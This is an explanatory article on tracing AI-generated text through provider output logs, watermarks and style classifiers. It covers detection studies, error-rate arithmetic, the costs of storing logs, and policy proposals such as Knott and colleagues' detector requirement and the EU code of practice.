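# Logging and Watermarking AI-Generated Text: How Provenance Records Work and What They Do for Trust in Writing

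## Why readers want to know where a text came from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a request. Most people first encountered one after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Such programs now write emails, school essays, product pages, news reports and fiction. The *provenance* of a text is who or what produced it, and when. Readers could usually learn who wrote a printed book from its title page, but for a web page or an application letter they now often have no such source.

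Engineers have two main ways to restore some of that information. The organisation that develops a model or offers it to users (the *provider*) can store everything its models write, so that people can check a doubtful passage against the stored text. The provider can also hide a faint statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Both methods work only with the provider's help, and neither covers everything most people mean when they ask whether AI wrote something.

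### What readers inferred from good writing

Writing a competent page used to take a person time. A reader could infer from a tidy lab report or a well-argued letter that the writer had put in some effort and knew enough about the subject to write about it coherently. The reader could also assume that a particular person would have to answer for the words. These inferences were never certain, since people hired ghostwriters, copied from each other and signed letters they had not read. But ghostwriters charge money and plagiarists risk discovery, so the inferences held often enough to be useful.

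A language model produces the same competent page in seconds, whether or not the person who asked for it understands the subject. Readers have been slow to take this into account. Jiaqi Zhu and co-author Molnar showed more than 1,300 people in the United States AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology, and varied what they told participants about the source. They told one group nothing, as in everyday life, Molnar explains in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*. That group credited the sender with as much mental effort as did people who were told that a human had written the message, according to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*.

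Some readers already suspect writers of using AI, even those who worked without it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts judged how likely it was that a language model had helped write each one. They thought it likely for every kind of abstract, including those that people had written alone, and they could not tell the kinds apart better than chance.

### How a language model writes

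Language models read and write text in *tokens*, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Suppose the text so far reads "The committee postponed its". The model might give "decision" a probability of 46%, "meeting" 31%, "vote" 14% and all other options the remaining 9%. A random draw then selects "meeting". The model assigns new probabilities for what follows "The committee postponed its meeting", and "until" probably ranks high. A page of prose takes several hundred of these draws. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024), a Brookings Institution guide, compares the process to rolling "virtual dice".

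Because a model draws each token at random, the same request can give a different text each time. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If each drawn token had a probability of one half, a particular run of 100 tokens would come up about once in 10^30 attempts. A long word-for-word match between a passage and something a model wrote earlier is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, unless both copy a common source. Short or forced answers, such as the boiling point of water, can easily match by coincidence because there are few ways to word them.

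The finished text contains no trace of the draws. It consists of ordinary characters, and only those characters are copied when someone pastes it into an email.

### Whether people can tell

Any method of spotting AI-generated text can fail in two ways, so measuring its accuracy takes two numbers. The *detection rate* is the share of AI-generated texts that the method correctly flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. Neither number means much alone. For example, a method that flags every text has a detection rate of 100%.

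Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust...*, measured how often human readers recognize AI-generated text and how often they mistake human writing for it. They took 150 articles from American publications, such as the *New York Times* and *Smithsonian Magazine*, and had language models write 150 counterparts with the same titles and subtitles. Four readers who seldom or never used language models for writing judged the first 60 articles. These readers correctly flagged 56.7% of the AI-generated articles and wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human-written ones, roughly what guessing would produce, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

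Five other readers, who all used language models heavily in their writing work, did far better. On the same 60 articles, they averaged a detection rate of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 4%, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the full 300 articles. Individually, they were less reliable. One of them caught at least 86% of the articles from earlier models but only 17% of those from o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study. When the researchers asked o1-pro to sound human, that reader caught none of its articles.

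Nine readers is a small sample, and the researchers recruited four of the experts because their backgrounds resembled that of the first good performer. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), a larger study, found a similar result, with 19 annotators averaging 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. Some people can therefore distinguish AI-generated text from human writing, but most people who read a newspaper or mark an essay lack this skill, and they can't tell that they lack it from how confident they feel.

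### How much text is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement so far in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran detection software on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited (95% interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. It ranges from 29.5% on .com addresses to about 6% on .gov and .edu ones.

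Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, used the same archive and one of the same detectors, and got 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put English-only pages at 32.8% a month later. That is a large disagreement, and the two error rates help to show where it comes from. If a share *p* of pages is AI-generated, and a detector has detection rate *d* and false positive rate *a*, the share it flags is

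*f* = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *a*,

and therefore *p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*).

Pew reported the flagged share *f* without this correction. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so *a* is near 0.01. Visokay and colleagues put the detector's detection rate on fully AI-generated English text at about 0.72. With those values, the correction raises Pew's 10% to roughly 13%, still far below 33%. The correction would give 33% only if the detector, as Pew used it, caught fewer than three in ten AI-generated pages.

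The difference must come partly from what each team counted. When Visokay and colleagues used the same software, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, which suggests that they set it to react to fainter signs of AI editing. They also dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, such as login screens. The upward trend, which both teams found, is better supported than either team's estimate of the level.

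Old pages also lower both figures. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to its methodology.

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The team then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found no disclosure of AI use in 193 of them.

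Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so outside checks are useful, and the audit includes two. GPTZero, a rival detector, gave the same result as Pangram on 88% of a 1,000-article sample. Pangram also flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, a period when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one.

### Four questions that look like one

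"Did AI write this?" can mean at least four things.

A teacher or an investigator may want to know whether a particular model wrote a text. The model's provider can tell them if it has kept the right records. It is much harder to determine whether *any* model wrote the text, because a "no" from one provider doesn't rule out other providers' models or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

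Whether a person wrote a text is a separate question, and sometimes a person and an AI both did. Of the newspaper articles that Pangram flagged, 43% were mixtures of human and AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes who had the ideas from who wrote the prose. A scientist who dictates findings to a chatbot and a student who rewrites a chatbot's argument in their own words have both used AI, but the scientist supplied the ideas and the student supplied the prose. A teacher would probably mind the student's use more.

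A text's origin is also some guide to whether it is true, though authorship and truth are separate questions. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), readers rated news fragments on one slider for "human or machine" and another for "legitimate or fake". Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human, and found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. They found none in the other 59 AI-labelled articles. Knowing the origin can therefore help an editor decide how thoroughly to check a text, but it doesn't replace checking.

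### Four kinds of answer

An *output log* is a provider's stored record of the text its models have generated. Researchers have proposed letting the public search these logs. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a detector can test for if it has the right secret number, or *key*. Anthropic, an AI company, announced a watermark for its Claude models in August 2026, which Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, describes as "imperceptible tweaks" to how the models choose words. *Signed metadata* is a statement of origin attached to a file and protected by a cryptographic signature. A *style classifier* is a program that estimates from the writing alone whether a text resembles a model's output.

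Logs, watermarks and signed metadata all require someone to act when the text is made or published. A classifier works without anyone's cooperation, so every measurement of web and news text above relies on one. Pangram and GPTZero are the best-known commercial examples. Pangram's developers train it on large numbers of human and AI texts until it can tell them apart. The open-source detector Binoculars instead measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, since a program that mostly picks probable tokens should produce fairly predictable prose.

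The best classifiers have become very good at detecting AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram's maker, tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a written instruction, each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Out of 9,687 documents written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one. People who argue for logs or watermarks by claiming that style detection does not work are relying on old results.

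An entry in an output log records that a provider's model produced particular words at a particular time. A classifier's score only estimates how closely a text resembles AI-generated writing, so it doesn't record where the text came from.

Style cannot reliably tell readers where a text came from. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost always identified the lab behind a text when it was Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The three strongest detectors wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's outputs, which would explain the similar style.

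Error rates also vary with the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues tuned an open version of Pangram to wrongly flag 1% of human-written test texts. On web pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, apparently because layout text on some sites triggered it. Detectors also have different thresholds for how much AI editing makes a text AI-generated. Desai and colleagues used some datasets that label a human text as AI-generated after a model has changed about 2% of its words. Pangram's threshold is higher, so the researchers could not score it on those texts.

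In October 2026, days after awarding the Caine Prize for African Writing, the organisers put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI. The organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case later that month. Another detector could have provided a second assessment of the style. If AI providers had offered a search of their output logs, it could have turned up dated records of the story's paragraphs, though an empty result would not have cleared the author.

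## The proposal to log everything a model writes

The idea of looking a text up in the provider's records is about as old as ChatGPT. In November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a watermark he was developing at OpenAI. He also asked why OpenAI, which controls the servers, shouldn't store everything its GPT models write "in a giant database" and check texts against that instead of watermarking them.

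Aaronson thought OpenAI could do this, and might even have to in high-stakes cases involving law enforcement. But he didn't see how the company could tell people whether GPT had written a text without potentially revealing how others were using GPT. He also thought it would be hard to use a database to distinguish text that only GPT would have written from text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

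Krishna, Song and colleagues demonstrated a searchable log in 2023, and later that year a group of AI researchers proposed legislation based on the idea.

### A condition for release

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* that an organisation should have to demonstrate a reliable detector for a model's output before releasing the model for public use. After release, anyone could use the detector for free to check whether the model had written all or part of a text. The twelve authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, worked together in a project of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, but wrote in a personal capacity.

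They compare the rule to food labelling. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but for some products their need is strong enough to justify making the producer tell them. Similarly, a teacher needs to know how much of an essay the student worked through, and a patient needs to know how carefully a doctor checked written advice. Some people will ignore laws that require them to label the AI-generated text they spread, so readers need a tool of their own.

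Knott and colleagues expected detectors that examine only the text to get rapidly worse as models learned to write more like people. They argued that only the provider could then make detection reliable, by building support for it into the model's software. So far this prediction looks wrong, because the best style classifiers did well in Desai and colleagues' tests. But the proposed detector has to determine whether a particular model wrote the text, and style is a poor guide to that. The case for involving providers now depends more on identifying which model wrote a text than on telling people and machines apart.

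Knott and colleagues describe three ways to build the detector. Providers could watermark their output, exploit its statistical features, or keep a private log of everything their models generate and run an ordinary plagiarism checker on it. The group felt that logging "needs more attention". The checker would have to search the log, and many of the companies that lead in text generation are also expert at search. Logging would be optional, because the group wants the statute to require only "a reliable detection mechanism" so that providers can change methods as technology changes.

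The rule would cover general-purpose models whose output reaches the public. It would exempt simple spelling checkers and models built for one client whose output stays inside that company. Firms that build products on someone else's model would have no duties, since the original provider's detector should still recognise the text. A detector that relies on a log can do this only if the text passes through the provider's servers. The group left open whether the rule should apply to models already in use and to code that developers post on public sites.

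For a short text, the detector would return a probability that the model wrote it, with a margin of error, and for a very short one it might return nothing. For a longer text, it would identify the segments that the model had probably written. Many documents mix a person's sentences with a model's suggestions. Knott and colleagues would treat such a text as human if the suggestions are sparse and as AI-generated if they are dense, but they don't give a threshold between the two.

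### One query for every provider

A teacher who suspects that a model wrote an essay doesn't know which model to check. Knott and colleagues therefore want an aggregator, a tool that sends the text to the detectors of all commonly used models and combines the results. It could not include every model, but they expect a few systems to dominate the market at any time. A company, a non-profit organisation, an international regulator or the providers themselves could run it.

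Combining detectors also combines their mistakes. If each of *n* detectors wrongly flags a share *a* of texts, and their errors are independent, the aggregator wrongly flags

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

of them. Ten detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each would together flag 9.6% of innocent texts. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.1%. In practice some errors would overlap, since a famous quotation could turn up in several logs at once, so the total would be somewhat lower. Even so, a detector that is good enough alone may not be good enough as one of ten.

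Srinivasan suggests a model for the institution, though for watermarks rather than logs. A body similar to ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names, could keep a public registry of detection services. It could also take over a detector when its developer goes out of business, because the watermarked texts would still be circulating. If the body ran the detectors itself, it could charge for each query, which would discourage people from editing a text and resubmitting it until it passed. It could share the fees with developers of open models to give them a reason to register. If policymakers regard free checking as a right, the developers would have to pay dues instead.

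Knott and colleagues chose free checking. They thought providers could recover some of the cost through advertising, small companies could build on open-source detectors, and governments could fund research. They didn't estimate the cost, so it's hard to judge whether advertising would come close to covering it. They weighed the expense against the drawbacks of having no detector, including the extra hours teachers spend checking work.

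The proposal also sets no maximum error rate. Regulators would decide what counts as reliable when they interpret the law, and would revise the standard as people found new ways to evade detection. The developer would have to show that its detector works against current evasion methods, using human and AI-generated samples that were not used to build it. A follow-up paper, *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), adds that developers should concentrate on avoiding false positives, which can damage a writer's reputation.

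### Whether a log makes the watermark redundant

Knott and colleagues treat logs and watermarks as alternatives. In 2024, a team of cryptographers and language researchers went further and asked why anyone who keeps a log would want a watermark.

*A Waterlog for Detecting and Tracing Synthetic Text from Large Language Models*, by Brimhall, Weller and colleagues, begins with the needs of investigators. Most watermarks carry a single bit, which indicates whether the text is marked. Someone investigating an impersonation or a disinformation campaign also wants to know which account requested the text, and with what prompt. A provider could give every user a separate key or encode more data in the word choices, but both make the watermark slower to check and possibly easier to destroy. In practice, the provider would look up the details in a database of outputs, prompts and users, and people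 could search that database directly without a watermark.

The team also objects that a watermark stores its evidence in the text, and the person who has the text may want to destroy that evidence. The provider keeps a log out of that person's reach, and logging doesn't require the provider to interfere with the model's choice of words.

Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, agree that a complete record is the ideal but draw the opposite conclusion. They define a *ledger* as the full list of prompts *x* and responses *u*:

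Π = ((*x*₁, *u*₁), (*x*₂, *u*₂), …).

An attribution rule *R* checks a passage against the ledger and returns 1 if the passage belongs to the provider and 0 if it doesn't. A watermark detector *V* uses only the passage and the key. It makes a false positive when *V* = 1 and *R* = 0, and a false negative when *V* = 0 and *R* = 1. By this definition, a watermark is good to the extent that *V* agrees with *R*.

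Song and Shahabi nevertheless consider a real ledger unsuitable for practical use. A leak would expose private conversations and make the provider liable. A ledger would also conflict with the "zero data retention" that some business services, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, offer customers. If the public could search it, it would need constant updating. They see a watermark as a way to check whether the model wrote a text without storing its responses. The provider fixes one short key at the start and uses it in place of a record that would grow with every response.

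The two teams disagree mainly about whether the provider will store the text anyway. A company that already keeps its users' chats would only need to add a search index. But for customers who chose a service because it keeps nothing, a log would create the archive they wanted to avoid. The purpose matters too. A school that only wants to know whether a certain chatbot wrote an essay needs only one bit, so Brimhall and colleagues' argument is much weaker there than in a police investigation.

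Even a perfect ledger needs a rule about what to ignore, because a user can tell a model to copy out a page of *The Hobbit*, and the page then enters the ledger as the model's output. Song and Shahabi propose rejecting any passage that the model was very likely to produce, given the prompt and the text so far. This rule excludes both the copied page and Aaronson's prime numbers. But to apply it, the provider has to know the prompt or record how probable the passage was when the model wrote it, so a log of the responses alone isn't enough to tell copied text from text the model composed.

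### Who holds the record

"Log everything" can mean three quite different arrangements. Suppose a magazine editor doubts one paragraph of a submission.

If each provider keeps a private log, as Knott and colleagues envisage, the editor's aggregator sends the paragraph to every provider, and each one searches its records and replies. The logged text never leaves the company that generated it, but every provider receives a piece of an unpublished manuscript. The editor also has to trust each reply, and a provider whose model wrote something harmful has a motive to deny it.

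Providers could instead send their records to a shared registry, so the editor needs only one search. Brimhall and colleagues designed their system, DREDGE, to accept entries from several providers. Each entry contains a short digest of the text's meaning and a sealed copy of details such as the prompt and the user's identity. The provider can later unseal this copy for an investigator. If the provider refuses, the investigator still learns that the paragraph is probably AI-generated. A shared registry requires rival companies to cooperate, and it puts traces of all their customers' texts in one place.

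A fully public log would let anyone download and search the record without trusting an operator, but it would also publish everybody's conversations with chatbots, and none of these researchers proposes one. DREDGE is a compromise in which the record holds digests instead of readable text, and outsiders can verify that the operator searched the whole record honestly. The digests may still reveal some of the text, because Brimhall and colleagues make them from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and found that they could reconstruct sentences from the embeddings with high accuracy. They accept the risk because the user's details stay sealed. They would also limit how often anyone can search, since a person with unlimited searches could keep rewording a text until it no longer matched.

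### Whether the law should require it

The best argument for a legal duty is that a provider who acts alone may lose customers. Knott and colleagues cite a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had kept a detector for ChatGPT's output unreleased for two years, though it was reportedly 99.9% effective on long enough texts. In a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use the product less if it supported reliable detection and a rival's did not. Survey answers don't always predict behavior, but a company could reasonably hesitate over that figure. A rule binding every large provider would remove most of the disadvantage of going first.

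Providers do have one selfish reason to recognise their own output. A model that trains repeatedly on text it wrote gets worse, an effect known as *model collapse*, so companies want to keep such text out of their training data. Knott and colleagues count this as an incentive to support detection. It gives companies a reason to build a detector, but they can filter their training data without making the detector public.

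Srinivasan argues against logs because the provider would have to store all output indefinitely, which is costly and may conflict with European data protection law. The log would also miss text from open-weight models. Srinivasan concludes that searching stored output is "unlikely to be a practical solution".

Paul Friedl objects to any uniform requirement that AI output be detectable, whatever the method. *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that scams, political deepfakes and harmless filler need different responses, and that a single technical requirement misses the people who do the most damage, because they can remove a mark or choose a system that never adds one. The more widely a detector is available, the easier it also is for them to practise evading it. Friedl would rather have regulators bring AI companies, platforms and researchers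 together in a permanent forum that keeps revising who gets which tools.

Knott and colleagues concede that state-backed propagandists won't comply with the rule and that police will have to find them by other means. Students who paste in a chatbot's answer just before a deadline are much easier to catch, and there are far more of them than propagandists. For everyday cases like these, requiring all providers to offer detection seems justified. But the fear of losing customers is not a reason to prefer logs to watermarks, and anyone who wants to make logs compulsory still has to show that they achieve enough beyond what watermarks do to justify storing everyone's text.

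In the 2024 paper, Knott and colleagues expect schools and employers to adopt the detectors voluntarily. Social media companies have less reason to, so the group would require them to check every post, label what is AI-generated and perhaps let users opt out of seeing it. Providers' logs would then have to handle constant queries about everything people post, as well as occasional ones from teachers and editors.

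### How far the proposal has got

Brimhall and colleagues built a working prototype and tested it on text from GPT-2 and OPT-13B, two models far weaker than current chatbots. On a laptop, adding or finding an entry took on the order of a few seconds, but a commercial service would need to log many responses every second.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make their models' output detectable as AI-generated, and an explanatory passage in the Act lists "logging methods" among the possible techniques. Knott and colleagues say their proposal influenced these rules. Pedreschi later became a vice-chair of the working group on providers' duties for the EU's voluntary code. That code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), commits signatories to offering detection tools, generally free of charge. It only encourages model developers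 to have a detector ready before release, which Knott and colleagues wanted to make compulsory. Logging is an optional extra in the code, and a provider can't rely on it alone.

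## How a searchable log recognises a text

If someone copies a chatbot's answer word for word, an ordinary text search can find it in a log. But people often change words, reorder sentences, cut passages or have another program rewrite it all. A useful search has to match the edited version to the original without flagging people who wrote about the same subject on their own.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built such a search to recognise text even after its wording had changed, and measured how well it works. They first attacked other detectors with DIPPER, a language model that rewrites whole paragraphs. They had trained it on pairs of paragraphs from different English translations of the same novel, which have the same meaning in different words. A single pass through DIPPER cut the detection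 rate of DetectGPT, a style-based detector, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

### From a stored answer to a score

In *retrieval detection*, the provider stores every response its model produces, and software called an encoder turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its content. When someone submits a doubtful passage, the same encoder turns it into a list too, and the software compares that list with every one in the log. If the highest similarity is above a threshold *T*, the passage counts as the model's output.

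Write **y**′ for the list that represents the passage and **y**ᵢ for the list that represents entry *i*. The score is

score = max over all *i* of (**y**′ · **y**ᵢ) / (|**y**′| |**y**ᵢ|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors, so that only their directions affect the score. An exact copy of a logged response scores 1, and rewriting usually lowers the score.

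The provider has to choose the threshold *T*. A lower threshold catches more paraphrases but also flags more people whose writing happens to resemble something in the log. Krishna and colleagues set *T* so that the search wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, and said that even 1% is probably too high in practice. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100.

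### Matching words or matching meaning

Krishna and colleagues tried two ways of comparing texts. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, matches words. It adds up the words that a passage shares with an entry, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and corrects for the entry's length. BM25 totals have no fixed maximum, so the team used them only to find the best entry. They then scored the match by word overlap:

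overlap = 2 × (shared words) / (words in passage + words in entry).

Suppose the log contains "The committee postponed its meeting until the spring". A light edit, "The committee delayed its meeting until next spring", shares six of its eight words with the original and scores 0.75. A heavier one, "Members put the session off until April", shares only "the" and "until" and scores 0.27.

The other approach compares embeddings, which can be similar even when two sentences have few words in common. The team used P-SP, an embedding model trained on paraphrases. It gives two human translations of the same paragraph an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.09 for two random paragraphs from the same book.

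Word matching usually recognised paraphrases better than embeddings did, probably because a rewritten page keeps most of its names, numbers and technical terms, and few other pages contain the same combination. Embeddings represent these details less precisely, so a different text on the same subject can score almost as high as a paraphrase.

### How many paraphrases the search found

The first experiments used small logs. Three models, GPT2-XL, OPT-13B and GPT-3.5, each answered 3,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and also continued passages from Wikipedia. DIPPER then rewrote the results at the strongest setting tested, which changes roughly 60% of the words and reorders the content. The human texts used to set the threshold were people's answers to the same questions and the real continuations of the same passages, which made the test harder than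 a comparison with unrelated human writing.

The search found every unedited text. The table gives the share of rewritten texts that Krishna and colleagues found in a log of 3,000 responses from the same model, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Answers, by words | Answers, by embeddings | Wikipedia-style, by words | Wikipedia-style, by embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 97.8% | 87.7% | 98.0% | 81.5% |
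| OPT-13B | 97.3% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.2% | 85.1% | 37.4% | 49.5% |

Most of these rates are far higher than those of the other detectors in the study. One of those detectors, a watermark, caught between 51% and 57% of the paraphrased texts from the two older models. But word matching found little more than a third of the paraphrases of Wikipedia-style text from GPT-3.5, the most capable of the three models.

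GPT-3.5 probably knew more of what the real articles contained, so its continuations were more like the human ones. The threshold then had to be high to avoid flagging the human texts, and many paraphrases fell below it. DIPPER's rewrites of GPT-3.5 also kept the original meaning less often, 88% of the time by the team's measure, compared with 94% or more for the older models. If the first explanation is right, factual writing by today's much better-informed models could be even harder to distinguish from human writing on the same facts.

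The main experiment used two much larger logs, one of 15 million passages that a fine-tuned model had written in the style of Project Gutenberg books and one of 15 million in the style of Wikipedia. The team paraphrased a subset of 2,000 passages and searched for the originals by word matching. As the log grew from 1 million entries to 15 million, the share of paraphrases found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for book passages and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia-style ones, again at a 1% false positive rate.

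### Storing a year of output

Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing ChatGPT's output would take 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk. They assumed 2 billion visits a month and 500 tokens per visit, or a trillion tokens at about five bytes each.

Usage has since grown enormously. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary, puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day. As a rough calculation, suppose that each message received a reply of 500 tokens. A year of replies would then take

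2.5 × 10⁹ × 365 × 500 × 5 bytes ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or 2.3 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), spread over about 0.9 trillion entries. Embeddings would more than double this. A list of 1,000 numbers at four bytes each takes 4,000 bytes, while the reply it represents takes only 2,500.

Google has published a more recent and far larger figure of over 3.2 quadrillion tokens processed a month in May 2026, according to its chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. At five bytes per token, a year at that rate comes to 192 petabytes. A log of responses would be much smaller, because Google counts input and output tokens together, and some applications use far more input than output. For example, *BRQGen* (2026), a system that checks software bug reports and asks follow-up questions, averaged at least 8,462 input tokens and at most 725 output tokens per report, depending on the model.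 If one in fifteen of Google's tokens were output, a year of output would take about 13 petabytes.

Any such estimate soon becomes outdated. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that Google's traffic from developers rose from roughly 19 billion tokens a minute in May to nearly 32 billion in October. Still, Krishna and colleagues put Google's search index at over 100 petabytes, so the largest companies could store a log of this size.

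Searching the log is more demanding. Krishna and colleagues' search took about one second for 15 million entries on a processor similar to a good laptop's. At the same speed, 0.9 trillion entries would take about 17 hours. A provider can divide the work among many machines, or use software that groups similar embeddings and searches only the most promising groups, which is much faster but sometimes misses the right entry. Krishna and colleagues didn't use this shortcut, so their detection rates don't include such misses.

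### The error budget

Each new entry is another chance for an innocent text to match something. The errors add up as they do when an aggregator combines several detectors. If a human-written text wrongly matches any one of *N* entries with probability *q*, and the comparisons are independent, the overall false positive rate is roughly

*a* ≈ *N* × *q*.

With a billion entries and an overall rate of 1%, *q* can be at most 0.01 / 10⁹ = 10⁻¹¹, or one error in 100 billion comparisons. For the 0.9 trillion entries estimated above, the limit is about one in 90 trillion.

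Word-for-word matching can easily meet this standard. Suppose again that the model gives each token of a passage a probability of one half. A match of 37 tokens happens by chance less than once in 100 billion comparisons. Since the match could begin at any of about 500 positions in an entry, it must be roughly nine tokens longer, or 46 in total. A log a thousand times larger would require only about ten more. A few sentences of ordinary, unedited prose are therefore enough even in an enormous log.

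To catch paraphrases, the search threshold has to allow for changed words, and no formula gives the probability that two people's accounts of the French Revolution will be similar enough to pass it. A watermark's designer can calculate a false positive rate from the statistics of the mark, but Krishna and colleagues think this would be harder for a log. The provider therefore has to run human-written texts through the search and count the false matches, and repeat the measurement as the log grows.

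The subjects of the entries matter as well as their number, because real entries come in clusters. In tests by Krishna and colleagues, entries on the same subject as the human texts lowered the detection rate much more than a larger number of unrelated ones. Adding 43,000 unrelated chatbot responses to the log of GPT2-XL's answers barely changed the rate for word matching, which went from 97.8% to 97.5%. Adding 6,000 answers to the same questions by the other two models instead lowered it to 95.2%, and lowered the rate for embeddings from 87.7% to 75.4%. The effect was larger still for Wikipedia-style text, where the rate for word matching fell from 98.0% to 78.7%.

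A commercial log would have many such clusters, because thousands of students may ask a chatbot about the same set book. Different models also tend to make the same points. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a study of AI-generated peer reviews, found that AI reviews of the same paper shared more claims with each other than human reviews did. Once the log holds one essay on *Macbeth*, a hundredth near-identical one adds little risk of a false match. But if a student's essay resembles the whole cluster, the search can't easily show which conversation it came from, or whether it came from any of them.

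Krishna and colleagues are optimistic about larger logs. They point out that long texts on the same subject soon diverge, and that the search compares a passage with one entry at a time. A person's essay might share a few points with each of a hundred entries without closely resembling any of them. Krishna and colleagues also used basic search methods, and a provider could add a second, more careful comparison of the best candidates or train an encoder for this task.

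The paper's data give more reason for optimism about some kinds of text than others. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in the log's size continued to lower the detection rate by as many percentage points as it did between 1 million and 15 million entries. At 0.9 trillion entries, the search would still find about 93% of paraphrased book passages, but only about 41% of the Wikipedia-style ones. Nobody has tested a log anywhere near that size, and the decline could level off or speed up.

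Knowing roughly when a text was written can narrow the search. A teacher who set an essay two weeks ago could search only the responses from those two weeks. This removes about 96% of a year's log, so each comparison can have an error rate 26 times higher without increasing the expected number of errors overall. An editor with an undated manuscript can't narrow the search this way.

### Short answers and mixed documents

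A short factual sentence, such as "The Treaty of Versailles was signed on 28 June 1919", can match many logged answers by coincidence. To avoid flagging such sentences, the provider must require a closer match, which makes the search miss short paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues measured this on a log of 2 million entries by cutting paraphrased passages to different lengths. The search found fewer than a quarter of the 20-token passages. The rate rose steeply for longer passages and began to level off at about 50 tokens, or roughly 36 words.

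Longer passages are no easier to recognise when the content leaves little choice of wording. Two competent translations of the same sentence will be similar whoever makes them, and so will two standard cover letters or two summaries of a football match. Krishna and colleagues say that for tasks like sentence-by-sentence translation, it may be impossible for any detector to tell human from AI-generated text. They also suggest that when a chatbot has recited a famous text, such as the Gettysburg Address, providers search the model's training data as well as the log, and treat a passage found in both as a quotation.

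Mixed documents are also hard to recognise, because only part of the text matches. Suppose a student writes a 500-word essay that includes 100 words copied from a 500-word response. Apart from common words such as "the", the essay and the response share only a fifth of their words. A score for the whole essay could easily fall below the threshold, even though one paragraph is an exact copy.

Krishna and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this on the 2-million-entry log of book passages. When they kept only half of each unedited response, the search found 86.2% of them. When they joined halves of two different responses, it found 94.7%, presumably because either half could produce a match. When they also paraphrased the pieces, the rate fell to 56–73%, depending on how they cut and combined them. None of these mixtures contained human writing, so the test doesn't directly cover the student's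 essay.

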